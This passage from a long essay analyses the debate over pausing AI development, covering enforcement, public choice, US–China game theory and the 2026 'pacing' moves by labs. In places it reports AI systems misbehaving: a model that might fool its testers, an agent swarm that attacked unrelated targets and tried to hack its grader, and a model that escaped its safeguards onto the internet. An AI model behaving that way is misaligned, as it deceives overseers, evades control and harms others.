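| Little evidence either way | Do not build | Build |
| Strong evidence of danger | Do not build | Restrict |

In 2023 almost everyone in the debate thought the middle row described the situation, at least for systems well beyond GPT-4. So the choice of default determined the answer, and each side could accuse the other of assuming its conclusion.

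A default replaces a calculation. Let B be the gain if AI goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Building AI is better than never building it as long as p is below B/(B + L). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A 33 percent risk would be worth running only if extinction were less than about twice as bad as success is good. The letter's rule amounts to setting the threshold close to zero, while Cowen in effect assumes that the risk is below the threshold until somebody shows otherwise. Using the formula would require agreeing on p, which Cowen declined to give.

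A default can still be reasonable if one kind of mistake is much harder to undo than the other. A laboratory that waits too long can still train its model later, whereas extinction is permanent. This supports placing the burden of proof on developers for the gravest risk, roughly where Mowshowitz placed it. It gives much weaker support to the letter's broader test, because societies can often repair the damage from propaganda or lost jobs. Cowen would reply that political restrictions are also hard to reverse.

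### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a new statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system "safely and controllably", and strong public support for it. The organisers' polling found 64 percent in favour and 5 percent for the status quo. The burden of proof stays with the developers, but the drafters fixed two of the faults that Mowshowitz had found in 2023. They asked for proof of safety instead of overall benefit, and they explicitly called the measure a prohibition.

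But scientific consensus forms slowly. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who is very worried about AI, compares science to a court that excludes evidence a sensible individual would use. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming caused by carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, perhaps eighty years before most scientists agreed on it. Cotra still values the slowness, because strict rules protect against bias and let people with different starting beliefs agree. She therefore has some sympathy for the argument that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Whether the slowness favours stopping or going ahead depends on who needs the consensus. Developers could be held back for decades if they need a consensus that superintelligence is safe, but the technology may arrive before governments act if they need a consensus that it is dangerous.

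Alexander has continued to criticise the assumption that nothing unusual will happen, and now applies the criticism to AI capability. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) addresses the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more capable. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument for placing the limit at any particular point, including just short of human ability. In his view, not knowing where progress will stop is no reason to think that it will stop somewhere convenient. This argument does not count against Cowen, who expected from the start that AI would transform the world. He and Alexander still disagree about whether more capable AI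 would be lethal.

Cowen's later position is a stricter version of the one he took with Roberts. The undated LessWrong post *Rationality is not reversed irrationality* describes Cowen's piece "Act like it is science", in which he called the debate about AI risk an exercise in managing personal anxiety. Many readers saw the piece as an isolated demand for rigor, a standard applied only to claims one dislikes. They have a point, since Cowen offered no model or data in 2023 for his forecast that the good would outweigh the bad. Columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) mentions in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that by September 2026 Cowen was also asking worriers for predictions that investors could use.

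A commenter on the LessWrong post asked for even a vague estimate of how much AI would add to the cost of cyberattacks over the next three years. The reply was that things were changing too fast, and that a poor numerical analysis was worse than none. Cowen had given much the same reason in 2023 for not putting a number on the risk of extinction.

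## Could a pause have been enforced, and would it have ended?

Cowen's main complaint in "The permanent pause?", his answer to the letter on Marginal Revolution, was that a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe is only as good as the officials who apply it. He quoted the letter's list of proposed institutions, from a new regulator to a system of audits, and remarked that few people opposed most of them, but he doubted that Washington could build them. He asked how well the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt-ceiling crisis, permitting reform, or basic foreign policy. He saw no sign that they had thought about public choice at all.

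### Why temporary rules last

Public choice is the branch of economics that explains government decisions by the incentives of politicians, officials and voters. Cowen named the field without spelling out its argument, which usually runs as follows. Officials are blamed if they approve a product that kills people, but not if they hold back one that would have saved as many, because nobody can identify the people it would have saved. So officials delay too much. Incentives also explain the old saying Cowen quoted, that "in politics there is nothing so permanent as the temporary". An agency's staff and the firms that have adapted to its temporary rules know what they would lose by repeal, while the people who would gain are scattered or have not started their companies yet.

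Alexander drew a different lesson from the same regulators. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the September 2023 debate, he argued that regulation usually fails by stopping good things along with bad ones. He wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975, had kept America free of major nuclear accidents by letting nobody build a plant until 2023. In fact, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and plants approved earlier kept opening for years. His other examples are better. The Food and Drug Administration approves few dangerous drugs but delays many useful ones, and San Francisco avoids bad new houses by approving almost no new houses. An AI agency like these would be maddening if the worst AI could do was send more spam, but people who think AI could kill everyone might reasonably accept it.

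Alexander saw a gap in this defence, because an AI system, unlike a drug, might try to fool the people testing it. If it could behave well during testing and badly afterwards, or do damage from inside the test environment, a regulator as slow as San Francisco's could still approve a dangerous system.

### The voluntary step and the fallback

Mowshowitz thought Cowen had mistaken the first step, a voluntary halt by the laboratories, for the whole plan. The attempt to get good regulation would come later, helped by the momentum of that agreement. Mowshowitz conceded that enforcing a pause by law would take nightmarish measures and lock in the current winners, and that he had no idea how to avoid this. But he thought these problems belonged to the later stages, because the laboratories would agree to the first six months.

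The weakness in this reply is that the companies had to agree to pause. The letter itself described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race", which made it unlikely that they would stop. They did not stop, so by the letter's own terms governments should have imposed a moratorium within weeks, with the problems Mowshowitz feared. Cowen was criticizing this likely government moratorium, while Mowshowitz was defending the voluntary pause he hoped for.

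Even the voluntary stage had a legal difficulty. Mowshowitz dismissed as false a claim, made to him at a gathering, that companies could not legally agree to such a pause. Any single company may stop work when it likes, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is closer to what antitrust law forbids. In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thought this was a real obstacle. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because Altman was talking about what one company can do by itself.

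### What an inspector could count

Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed on what enforcement would look like, whether or not they wanted it. Governments would ban training above a compute limit, such as the amount used for GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone or put them under lighter rules. They would track high-performance chips at home, refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause, and apply the kind of diplomatic pressure that supports nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

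Enforcing a pause is at least conceivable because a large training run is hard to hide. Gerald Monroe, who argued in the comments that a pause would never happen, suggested that governments keep a register of every site with 10,000 or more H100s, the leading AI chips at the time, and find unregistered sites by their heat and electricity use. He also wanted live audits of what model each cluster was running, who was paying and under what licence. He meant this to catch dangerous systems that escaped while the laboratories carried on at full speed, but the same register would help enforce a ban.

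Mowshowitz wanted the limit placed on training, partly because inspectors would have much less to look for once a model was finished. He added that China or anybody else could more easily disregard a limit placed elsewhere. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta model whose files had leaked online that March. OpenAI could at least cut off access to GPT-4, but nobody could recall Llama's files after thousands of people had copied them.

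The means to enforce a pause did not exist in the spring of 2023. Manheim, who wanted strong international limits on AI, conceded in the debate that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, much less enforce one. He also thought that, without some assurance, nobody would believe a single company or country that announced a halt. He wanted governments to begin by monitoring compute, making clear that existing laws applied to AI, and committing to build an international regime.

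A pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Training methods improve and computers get faster, and Alexander pointed out that someone will eventually be able to train a cutting-edge system on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict less and less powerful computers or give up. He tested this with a forecasting tool that in 2023 predicted the Singularity would arrive in 2040. By restricting everyone's computing resources, he could delay it until 2070 at the latest.

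### Belrose's list

Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", which Alexander quoted at length, gave the most detailed account of how a pause might fail. She assumed that some countries would pause and others would not. Illegal laboratories would spring up in the pausing countries and rent computing power from abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign companies, and they could do so remotely, without moving. Officials would have to vet safety research in case it also made models more capable, which would slow the research. Cowen had touched on this last problem when he asked whether safety testing could really keep improving if progress stopped.

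Hidden laboratories are the least convincing of these risks for 2023. Only two to four companies in the world could then have trained anything beyond GPT-4, and a secret competitor would have needed similar money and staff, plus thousands of chips in a country beyond the reach of export controls. As Belrose also pointed out, the danger would have grown with each year of a longer ban as hardware became cheaper and smaller. A talent drain is easier to believe, because researchers would have needed only a job offer to leave.

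She expected the politics to go even worse. Whether to lift the pause would become a culture-war question almost unrelated to the state of safety research. The pausing countries would quarrel with the others and among themselves, possibly with weapons. On this point she quoted Yudkowsky on his willingness to bomb rogue data centres. As countries outside the pause caught up, pressure would mount until governments lifted it in a hurry.

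Manheim called this a straw man. He said he had proposed early restrictions as a stopgap while governments negotiated lasting rules, whereas Belrose was attacking a temporary halt by a few countries with nothing to follow it. Belrose answered that calling a measure a stopgap did not ensure a global agreement would follow. She asked what would happen if it never did, and Manheim could not guarantee that it would.

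She also opposed a worldwide ban even if it could be enforced. In her exchange with Manheim, she put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if governments enforced one, and the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment at only 1 to 2 percent, so better chip monitoring would not have changed her mind. Alexander, whose estimate of the danger was far higher, thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties fail because countries do not sign them or do not keep them, as with the agreements on climate change, and that ordinary voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their gaming computers.

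### What treaties have managed

Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals. He admitted that neither was quite what Monroe had in mind and told him not to feel any pressure to settle the bet.

CFCs are a better example than cloning because no large industry stood to lose from the cloning ban. Refrigerators and spray cans all over the world depended on CFCs, which were replaced with something more expensive. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also barred its members from trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as a pause might bar the sale of chips. But CFC manufacturers had substitutes to sell, while a company forbidden to train a more capable model has only its old one.

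Both men kept returning to the example of nuclear weapons. Monroe saw a failure, since many countries had built the bomb and the great powers limited their arsenals only after building enormous ones. Manheim saw a partial success, since fewer countries have the bomb than would have had it without the treaties. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. That supports Manheim if the aim is to make a technology rarer and slow its spread. But Manheim also told Monroe that a single hostile superintelligence, unlike a single bomb, would almost certainly destroy the world. If that is so, a treaty that let through as many countries as the nuclear one has would delay the danger without removing it.

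In a summary quoted by Alexander, Manheim said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium was harder to get than he had argued. He still thought a treaty could do good even if it fell well short of its purpose. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, did not prevent the next war, but he thought it had changed a great deal.

### Whether it would have ended

Barnett took Cowen's saying about the temporary seriously. "The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause", his contribution to the debate, cites the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground, various bans on genetic engineering, and regulation so strict that it nearly stopped what it regulated, as with nuclear power plants for several decades. Barnett argued that an AI pause might likewise last much longer than its advocates had planned, and would then either collapse or need increasingly harsh international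 pressure to maintain. He opposed most kinds of pause for this reason, though he was willing to consider a licensing system.

His precedents are mixed. The ban on nuclear testing began with a temporary halt in 1958, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and the lasting ban came from a treaty two years later. Nuclear plants provide evidence for both sides. In 1976 California banned new ones until there was a way to dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force more than forty years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new licences after the Three Mile Island accident, but later resumed. Other temporary halts have also ended. The biologists who stopped their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 started again after the Asilomar meeting agreed on rules. In October 2014 the American government suspended funding for certain experiments that could make viruses such as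 influenza more dangerous, and it lifted the suspension in December 2017, after three years rather than six months. The next president revoked the 2023 American order that made companies register their largest training runs.

Public choice theory does not clearly predict that a pause would be permanent either. A rule lasts when some organised group gains from it. San Francisco's homeowners gain from a shortage of houses, which helps explain how California came close to banning new ones without a police state. In AI, the organised groups with money favour building. Belrose expected mounting pressure to lift a pause, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's fear that nobody would lift it, at least in the same country at the same time. The public is the best candidate for a group that would keep a pause going. Holly Elmore, who led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, argued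 that people in most Western countries hated AI and wanted it stopped. Manheim thought a decade-long delay was plausible, but he did not accept that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everybody agreed it had become irrelevant.

Hanson's objection, that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety, is more awkward for the letter's supporters than Barnett's. If six months of work could not guarantee that the next system was safe, the reasoning that justified those six months would justify six more. Aaronson raised the same problem when he asked when it would be safe to resume. One answer is to tie the end of the pause to an event instead of a date. Alexander described a version in which governments hold AI back until a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration is in place, and the regulator then decides case by case. People could observe when that pause ended, but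 the agency would decide how long AI stayed restricted, which brings back Cowen's worry about agencies.

Katja Grace, who has long worked on forecasting AI, thinks the fear that a pause would never end is misplaced. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compared people who hold it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its advocates believe, people will not forget about it and can still decide to start again. She also thinks that regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much. Her argument about restarting does not depend on that claim, so someone who shared Cowen's view of the risk could accept it. It is less persuasive about partial restrictions, which can linger because nobody is angry enough to repeal them.

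### The call of September 2026

Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from AI company employees that now has 1,386 signatories, said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development deliberately. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. By August the leading laboratories had gone noticeably quiet. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (19 August 2026), the columnist M.G. Siegler compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when cars must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that nobody had made any formal agreement. In early September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

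Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

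Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators get offices, badges and company laptops, and can check whether a company is doing what it promised. The 2023 letter had no such means of verification. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center. Mowshowitz had valued that test mainly as a rehearsal, and it seems to have been useful in this one respect.

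Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He likened learning about dangerous models from the models of the day to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research. But the letter's drafters also asked for shared and audited safety protocols, and Amodei proposes common safety standards as his second step. The companies could have started on those in 2023 without better models.

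Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman quickly agreed and promised the evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Cowen had worried in 2023 that a pause would entrench the incumbents. Public choice theory gives reason to be suspicious when the leading firms ask for rules, but it does not settle whether the rules are good.

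The government did not react as Cowen had feared; he had expected politicians to seize on a pause and extend it. Two days after the essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, his former AI czar, told the companies they could slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted the industry disciplined by product liability, which makes firms pay for harm their products cause, rather than by a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

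Sacks had a point. He argued, much like Mowshowitz in 2023, that a company that wants to stop doesn't need a law. The employees had explained that companies seldom stop because each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The companies' actions over the following months are therefore a fair test of how far a voluntary slowdown can go.

### What the companies have done

Both leading companies delayed some training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and onto the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. No security incident at Anthropic had prompted this. Like the 2023 letter,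 the announcement gave a minimum length for the delay and no maximum. That summer James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer, had predicted in his newsletter *Faster, Please!* that profit-seeking companies would not act unless government took the lead. He was wrong that they would not act, though the scale of their delays is closer to his prediction.

According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has encouraged similar steps across the industry in an Accord on Super Intelligence. The essay sets out five principles for a federal law, including mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. The principles are still proposals, as is a plan to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published the same day.

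Evaluators without legal backing may be of little use. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist David Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. Anthropic's evaluators can report a broken promise but cannot fine anybody. Karpf also observed that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation.

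The most novel measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the period at 60 to 90 days. The waiting period limits use, which Mowshowitz had considered much harder to police than training. Nobody can tell from counting chips whether researchers are using a new model to design its successor or to test its safety, so someone has to be on site, where Cowen's question of how to separate progress from safety work will come up every day.

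Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Their figures, from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The figures for the waiting periods also assume that the rule stays in force throughout the coming acceleration.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
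|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before using a new model for AI research | Proposed as law | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait | Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks; about 4 weeks |
| Six weeks' delay to one pre-training run | Anthropic, until at least January | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

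Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, it supports Mowshowitz's expectation about the original pause, that stopping large training runs while all other research continues changes the timetable very little. On this estimate, a company gains one day for every two or three weeks it holds back a run. Lifland's group wants much more, starting with a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

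Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was angrier in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

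Anton Leicht considers a pause a blunder but is more sympathetic to pacing, by which he means choosing how fast AI advances and changing the speed as institutions catch up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he complained that no one knows what pacing means in practice. He still expects governments to try it at some point, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

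Amodei himself still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Cowen went further. When a friend asked him that summer, before the September call, what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much", though he allowed that economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed. The small delays in Lifland's table are consistent with this. But Cowen's answer is hard to reconcile with "The permanent pause?", because if so little can slow AI down, a temporary pause is unlikely to become permanent. Cowen could reply that a lasting American pause would hurt America without stopping anyone else, but that argument is more about rivals than bureaucracy.

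Alexander had described a version of Amodei's argument in 2023, the "surgical pause". The idea is to wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have advanced models to study, and then pause only as long as the leader's lead allows. He noted that OpenAI and an earlier DeepMind had promised something similar, "with varying levels of believability". The delays of 2026 make those promises a little more believable, but they do not yet show that a company would give up its whole lead.

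In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that a federal law should not prevent states from regulating frontier AI more strictly, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. Disagreeing with Sacks, he argued that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. He still thought Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", and objected that by racing to set an example the company also gives its rivals a reason to race. His approach to enforcement centres on hardware, much as it did in 2023. He supported three bills on chips that Amodei backs, though he had not yet reviewed them in full.

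## Would a pause have helped China and other rivals catch up?

Even a well-enforced American moratorium would have bound only the companies within reach of American officials, and much of Cowen's case against slowing down was about everyone else. In the essay reprinted by the Free Press, he wrote that Americans were "right now the AI leaders" and that if they waited, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no chance of a deal to avoid this, given the state of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization.

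It isn't clear what Cowen meant by a more Chinese alignment problem. He may have meant that Chinese laboratories would build the most powerful systems and give them the Chinese government's aims. That is a good reason to want America ahead, but it assumes that people can give such a system aims it will keep, which Alexander and Mowshowitz doubted. If nobody can control the system, it makes little difference whether a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco builds it. Cowen may instead have meant that Chinese engineers would take less care over the same problem. He offered no evidence for this, and by 2023 Beijing was already regulating AI more actively than Washington, though mostly to control content.

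Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the September 2023 debate, wanted America to lead for another reason. He thought a few laboratories on friendly terms, ideally all in the United States, could more easily avoid racing each other near the end. He told Alexander that he was mostly not worried about Chinese values or carelessness.

### Israel, Japan and the talent drain

In "The game theory of an AI pause", a Marginal Revolution post introducing his Bloomberg column, Cowen wrote that the issues went "well beyond China". He argued that if America stopped work on AI, allies such as Israel and Japan might start programmes of their own, and models like GPT-4 would spread to more countries, which the letter's supporters wanted to avoid. He did not set out a game or say how long the new programmes would take.

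New labs would have taken too long to catch up during a six-month pause. Mistral, which researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in April 2023, made one of the fastest starts of any AI lab, and it still needed some ten months to get near GPT-4. An ally would also have kept its access to GPT-4, which OpenAI could have gone on selling throughout the pause. Cowen's argument is stronger against a pause of several years, and he expected politicians to extend this one to that length.

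The spread he feared happened even though there was no pause. Willison listed 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 at the end of 2024, including five from China and one, AI21 Labs, from Israel.

Cowen warned in the column of a talent drain from "some of America's most innovative companies", but a researcher who left OpenAI for a start-up across town would have been no loss to the country. Researchers would have helped a rival country only by joining a foreign laboratory with enough chips to make use of their skills, and very few such laboratories existed in 2023. A pause lasting years would have given other countries time to build more.

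### Two versions of the race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the way economists usually do. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks losing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither cooperates and both end up worse off than if they had.

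Suppose that America and China can each pause or race, and score the outcomes with invented numbers. America's score comes first in each box.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gives America a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if China pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. If these payoffs are right, Cowen was right too, unless something punishes the side that cheats.

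If both governments think a race might produce a system nobody can control, each loses 3 points in every box where either one races, because the damage would reach both countries whoever built the system.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

America now does better by matching China's choice. It gets 3 from pausing and 2 from racing if China pauses, and −2 from racing and −3 from pausing if China races. It is therefore stable for both countries to pause, and also for both to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

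The outcome depends on how much each country trusts the other to pause. Let q be the probability America assigns to China really pausing. Pausing is then worth 3q − 3(1 − q), or 6q − 3, to America, and racing is worth 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, so pausing is better when q is above one half. If fear of losing control subtracts d points instead of 3, and d is more than 2, pausing is better when q is above 1/(d − 1). At d = 11, America should pause if it thinks the chance that China will pause is above one in ten. When d is 2 or less, pausing is never better.

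Inspection helps in both tables. In the second, it raises q. In the first, it shortens the time during which a country benefits from cheating. If the other country spots a forbidden training run and quickly restarts its own, the cheat gets 5 points for a few weeks and 1 point afterwards.

Both governments have to fear losing control, though. If the Chinese government doesn't, it will race whatever America does, and America's best answer is to race as well, however frightened Americans are. Cowen thought extinction was a distant possibility and expected no cooperation, so he was in effect using the first table. Mowshowitz and Alexander thought the danger was large enough to justify using the second, at least for Americans, but they had much less evidence about how Beijing saw it.

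Cowen's examples of failed cooperation don't show which table applies, because governments have few reasons to fear that a broken World Trade Organization will kill them. A closer comparison is the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963, which America and the Soviet Union signed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because the two could not agree on inspections.

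### How long was the lead?

In 2023, Mowshowitz replied to the worry about China that six months would not erase a real lead. Alexander took the worry more seriously. In his summary of the September debate, he described pausing as burning time in a race. If America paused and China didn't, America would end the pause where it began, with China closer behind. He thought the same would happen among companies. Those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so without good enforcement, a pause would let the others gain on them.

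In his example of a surgical pause, Alexander assumed China was two years behind, which would allow a pause of just under two years. He also noted that China had so far only copied American advances. In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding similarly argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Americans overrated Chinese language models and that US regulation would not give China the lead.

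The gap turned out to be smaller than in Alexander's example. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag in hacking ability for models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

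| Estimate | China's lag | Share of it that a six-month pause equals |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's example, 2023 | 24 months | 25% |
| Epoch AI, largest gap since 2023 | 14 months | 43% |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 86% |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 86 to 100% |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | 200% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The last two cover only downloadable models, and none of the measured figures can include models that American laboratories keep for their own use. Still, the American lead has clearly enough shrunk. If GPT-4's lead over its first Chinese equal was near the top of Epoch AI's range, Mowshowitz was right about 2023, since America could have lost the full six months to a pause and stayed ahead. A six-month pause by America alone in December 2026 would last twice as long as the lead Raschka measured.

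A six-month pause would probably have set the labs back by less than six months, because other research would have continued. At the rate Lifland estimated for Anthropic's recent delay, it would have set them back nine to 13 days. That rate surely gets worse the longer large training runs stop, but even at ten times the rate, the setback would have been three or four months. Countries that copy the labs' work would also have slowed down, because they would have had less to copy.

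Chips matter as much as models to whether China could catch up. According to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making them. A country with far more computing power can lose a few months' lead in models and regain it. But a pause that stopped training and left chip factories running would let China work on its larger disadvantage, chipmaking, throughout the pause. A long pause would therefore be riskier for the United States than a short one, even if everyone complied.

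### The pause that nobody proposed

The 2023 letter was vague about whether it wanted a unilateral pause, by one country or company, or a mutual pause that all the main competitors would accept and could check. Its fallback, a government moratorium, might in practice have applied only in the United States, so it was reasonable for Cowen to ask what China would do. He also considered a mutual pause, though only for a sentence, and said why he thought it impossible.

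In March 2026, Alexander complained that other opponents don't get even that far. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter of a pause proposes negotiating with China for a transparent and enforceable pause on both sides. The opponent replies that China will race ahead while America pauses alone, and gives the same reply to everything else until somebody cuts his microphone.

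The supporter makes a serious case that the United States and China could agree to a pause. Scientists from the two countries have held fairly successful low-level talks, Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI risk, and a country that is losing the race has more reason to stop it. The two governments could monitor each other's data centres less intrusively than they have monitored nuclear weapons. They could agree on what would trigger a pause and what would end it, and keep the agreement ready in case a frightening accident made both more willing to pause. During a pause, people could keep using the chatbots they already had.

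Alexander quoted three sources to support his claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause. The campaign group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China must sign. Yudkowsky writes that the aim is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the main speech at a recent protest, wants conditional promises first from company heads, then from America and China, then from everyone else.

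Mowshowitz thought the caricature was mostly accurate, although he didn't think it was time to pause yet. Sacks came close to fitting it that August, when he warned that a regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He was arguing about an American regulator, so the comparison isn't exact, but he too treated China's choice as settled before anyone had asked.

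Some readers accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. He answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that good objections existed and that he had said so in the post, but he complained that public argument seldom reached them. Commenters on his blog did discuss them. One argued that the pause would have to cover chip production, chip factories and research into both, or China would catch up. Another replied that because China was behind, it had more reason to sign now than it would have in two years. A third imagined China cheating several years into a pause. America would quickly detect the cheating and restart, but its lead would have shrunk from ten years to two because China had spent the pause building factories.

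One reader suggested that China could train AI in secret on the phones of everyone who uses WeChat, reserving 2 percent of each battery for it. Other readers made rough calculations and thought the idea hopeless, because phone chips are poor at training and the connections between phones are slow.

Readers also distrusted their own government, a harder problem that Cowen had not raised. One expected an American intelligence or military agency to cheat in secret whatever the public wanted. Another put the chance of the American military accepting Chinese inspectors at close to zero. He concluded that both governments might deliberately negotiate monitoring that did not work, so that a treaty to pause would in practice be an agreement to cheat. Someone answered that even this would slow development, because the hope of enormous profits drives the race and secret programmes can't refine their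 systems on millions of users. The reply was that safety researchers would be left studying the last public model while the secret ones advanced. In the tables' terms, q would fall on both sides at once, and the safety work meant to justify the pause would fall behind.

Another reader asked what supporters would do if China refused. He suspected that many would want to pause anyway, and thought that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, encouraged this suspicion. Alexander had addressed part of this in 2023, arguing that America could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries did. China's likely refusal was therefore no reason not to ask, unless the talks created so much momentum that America signed a bad deal.

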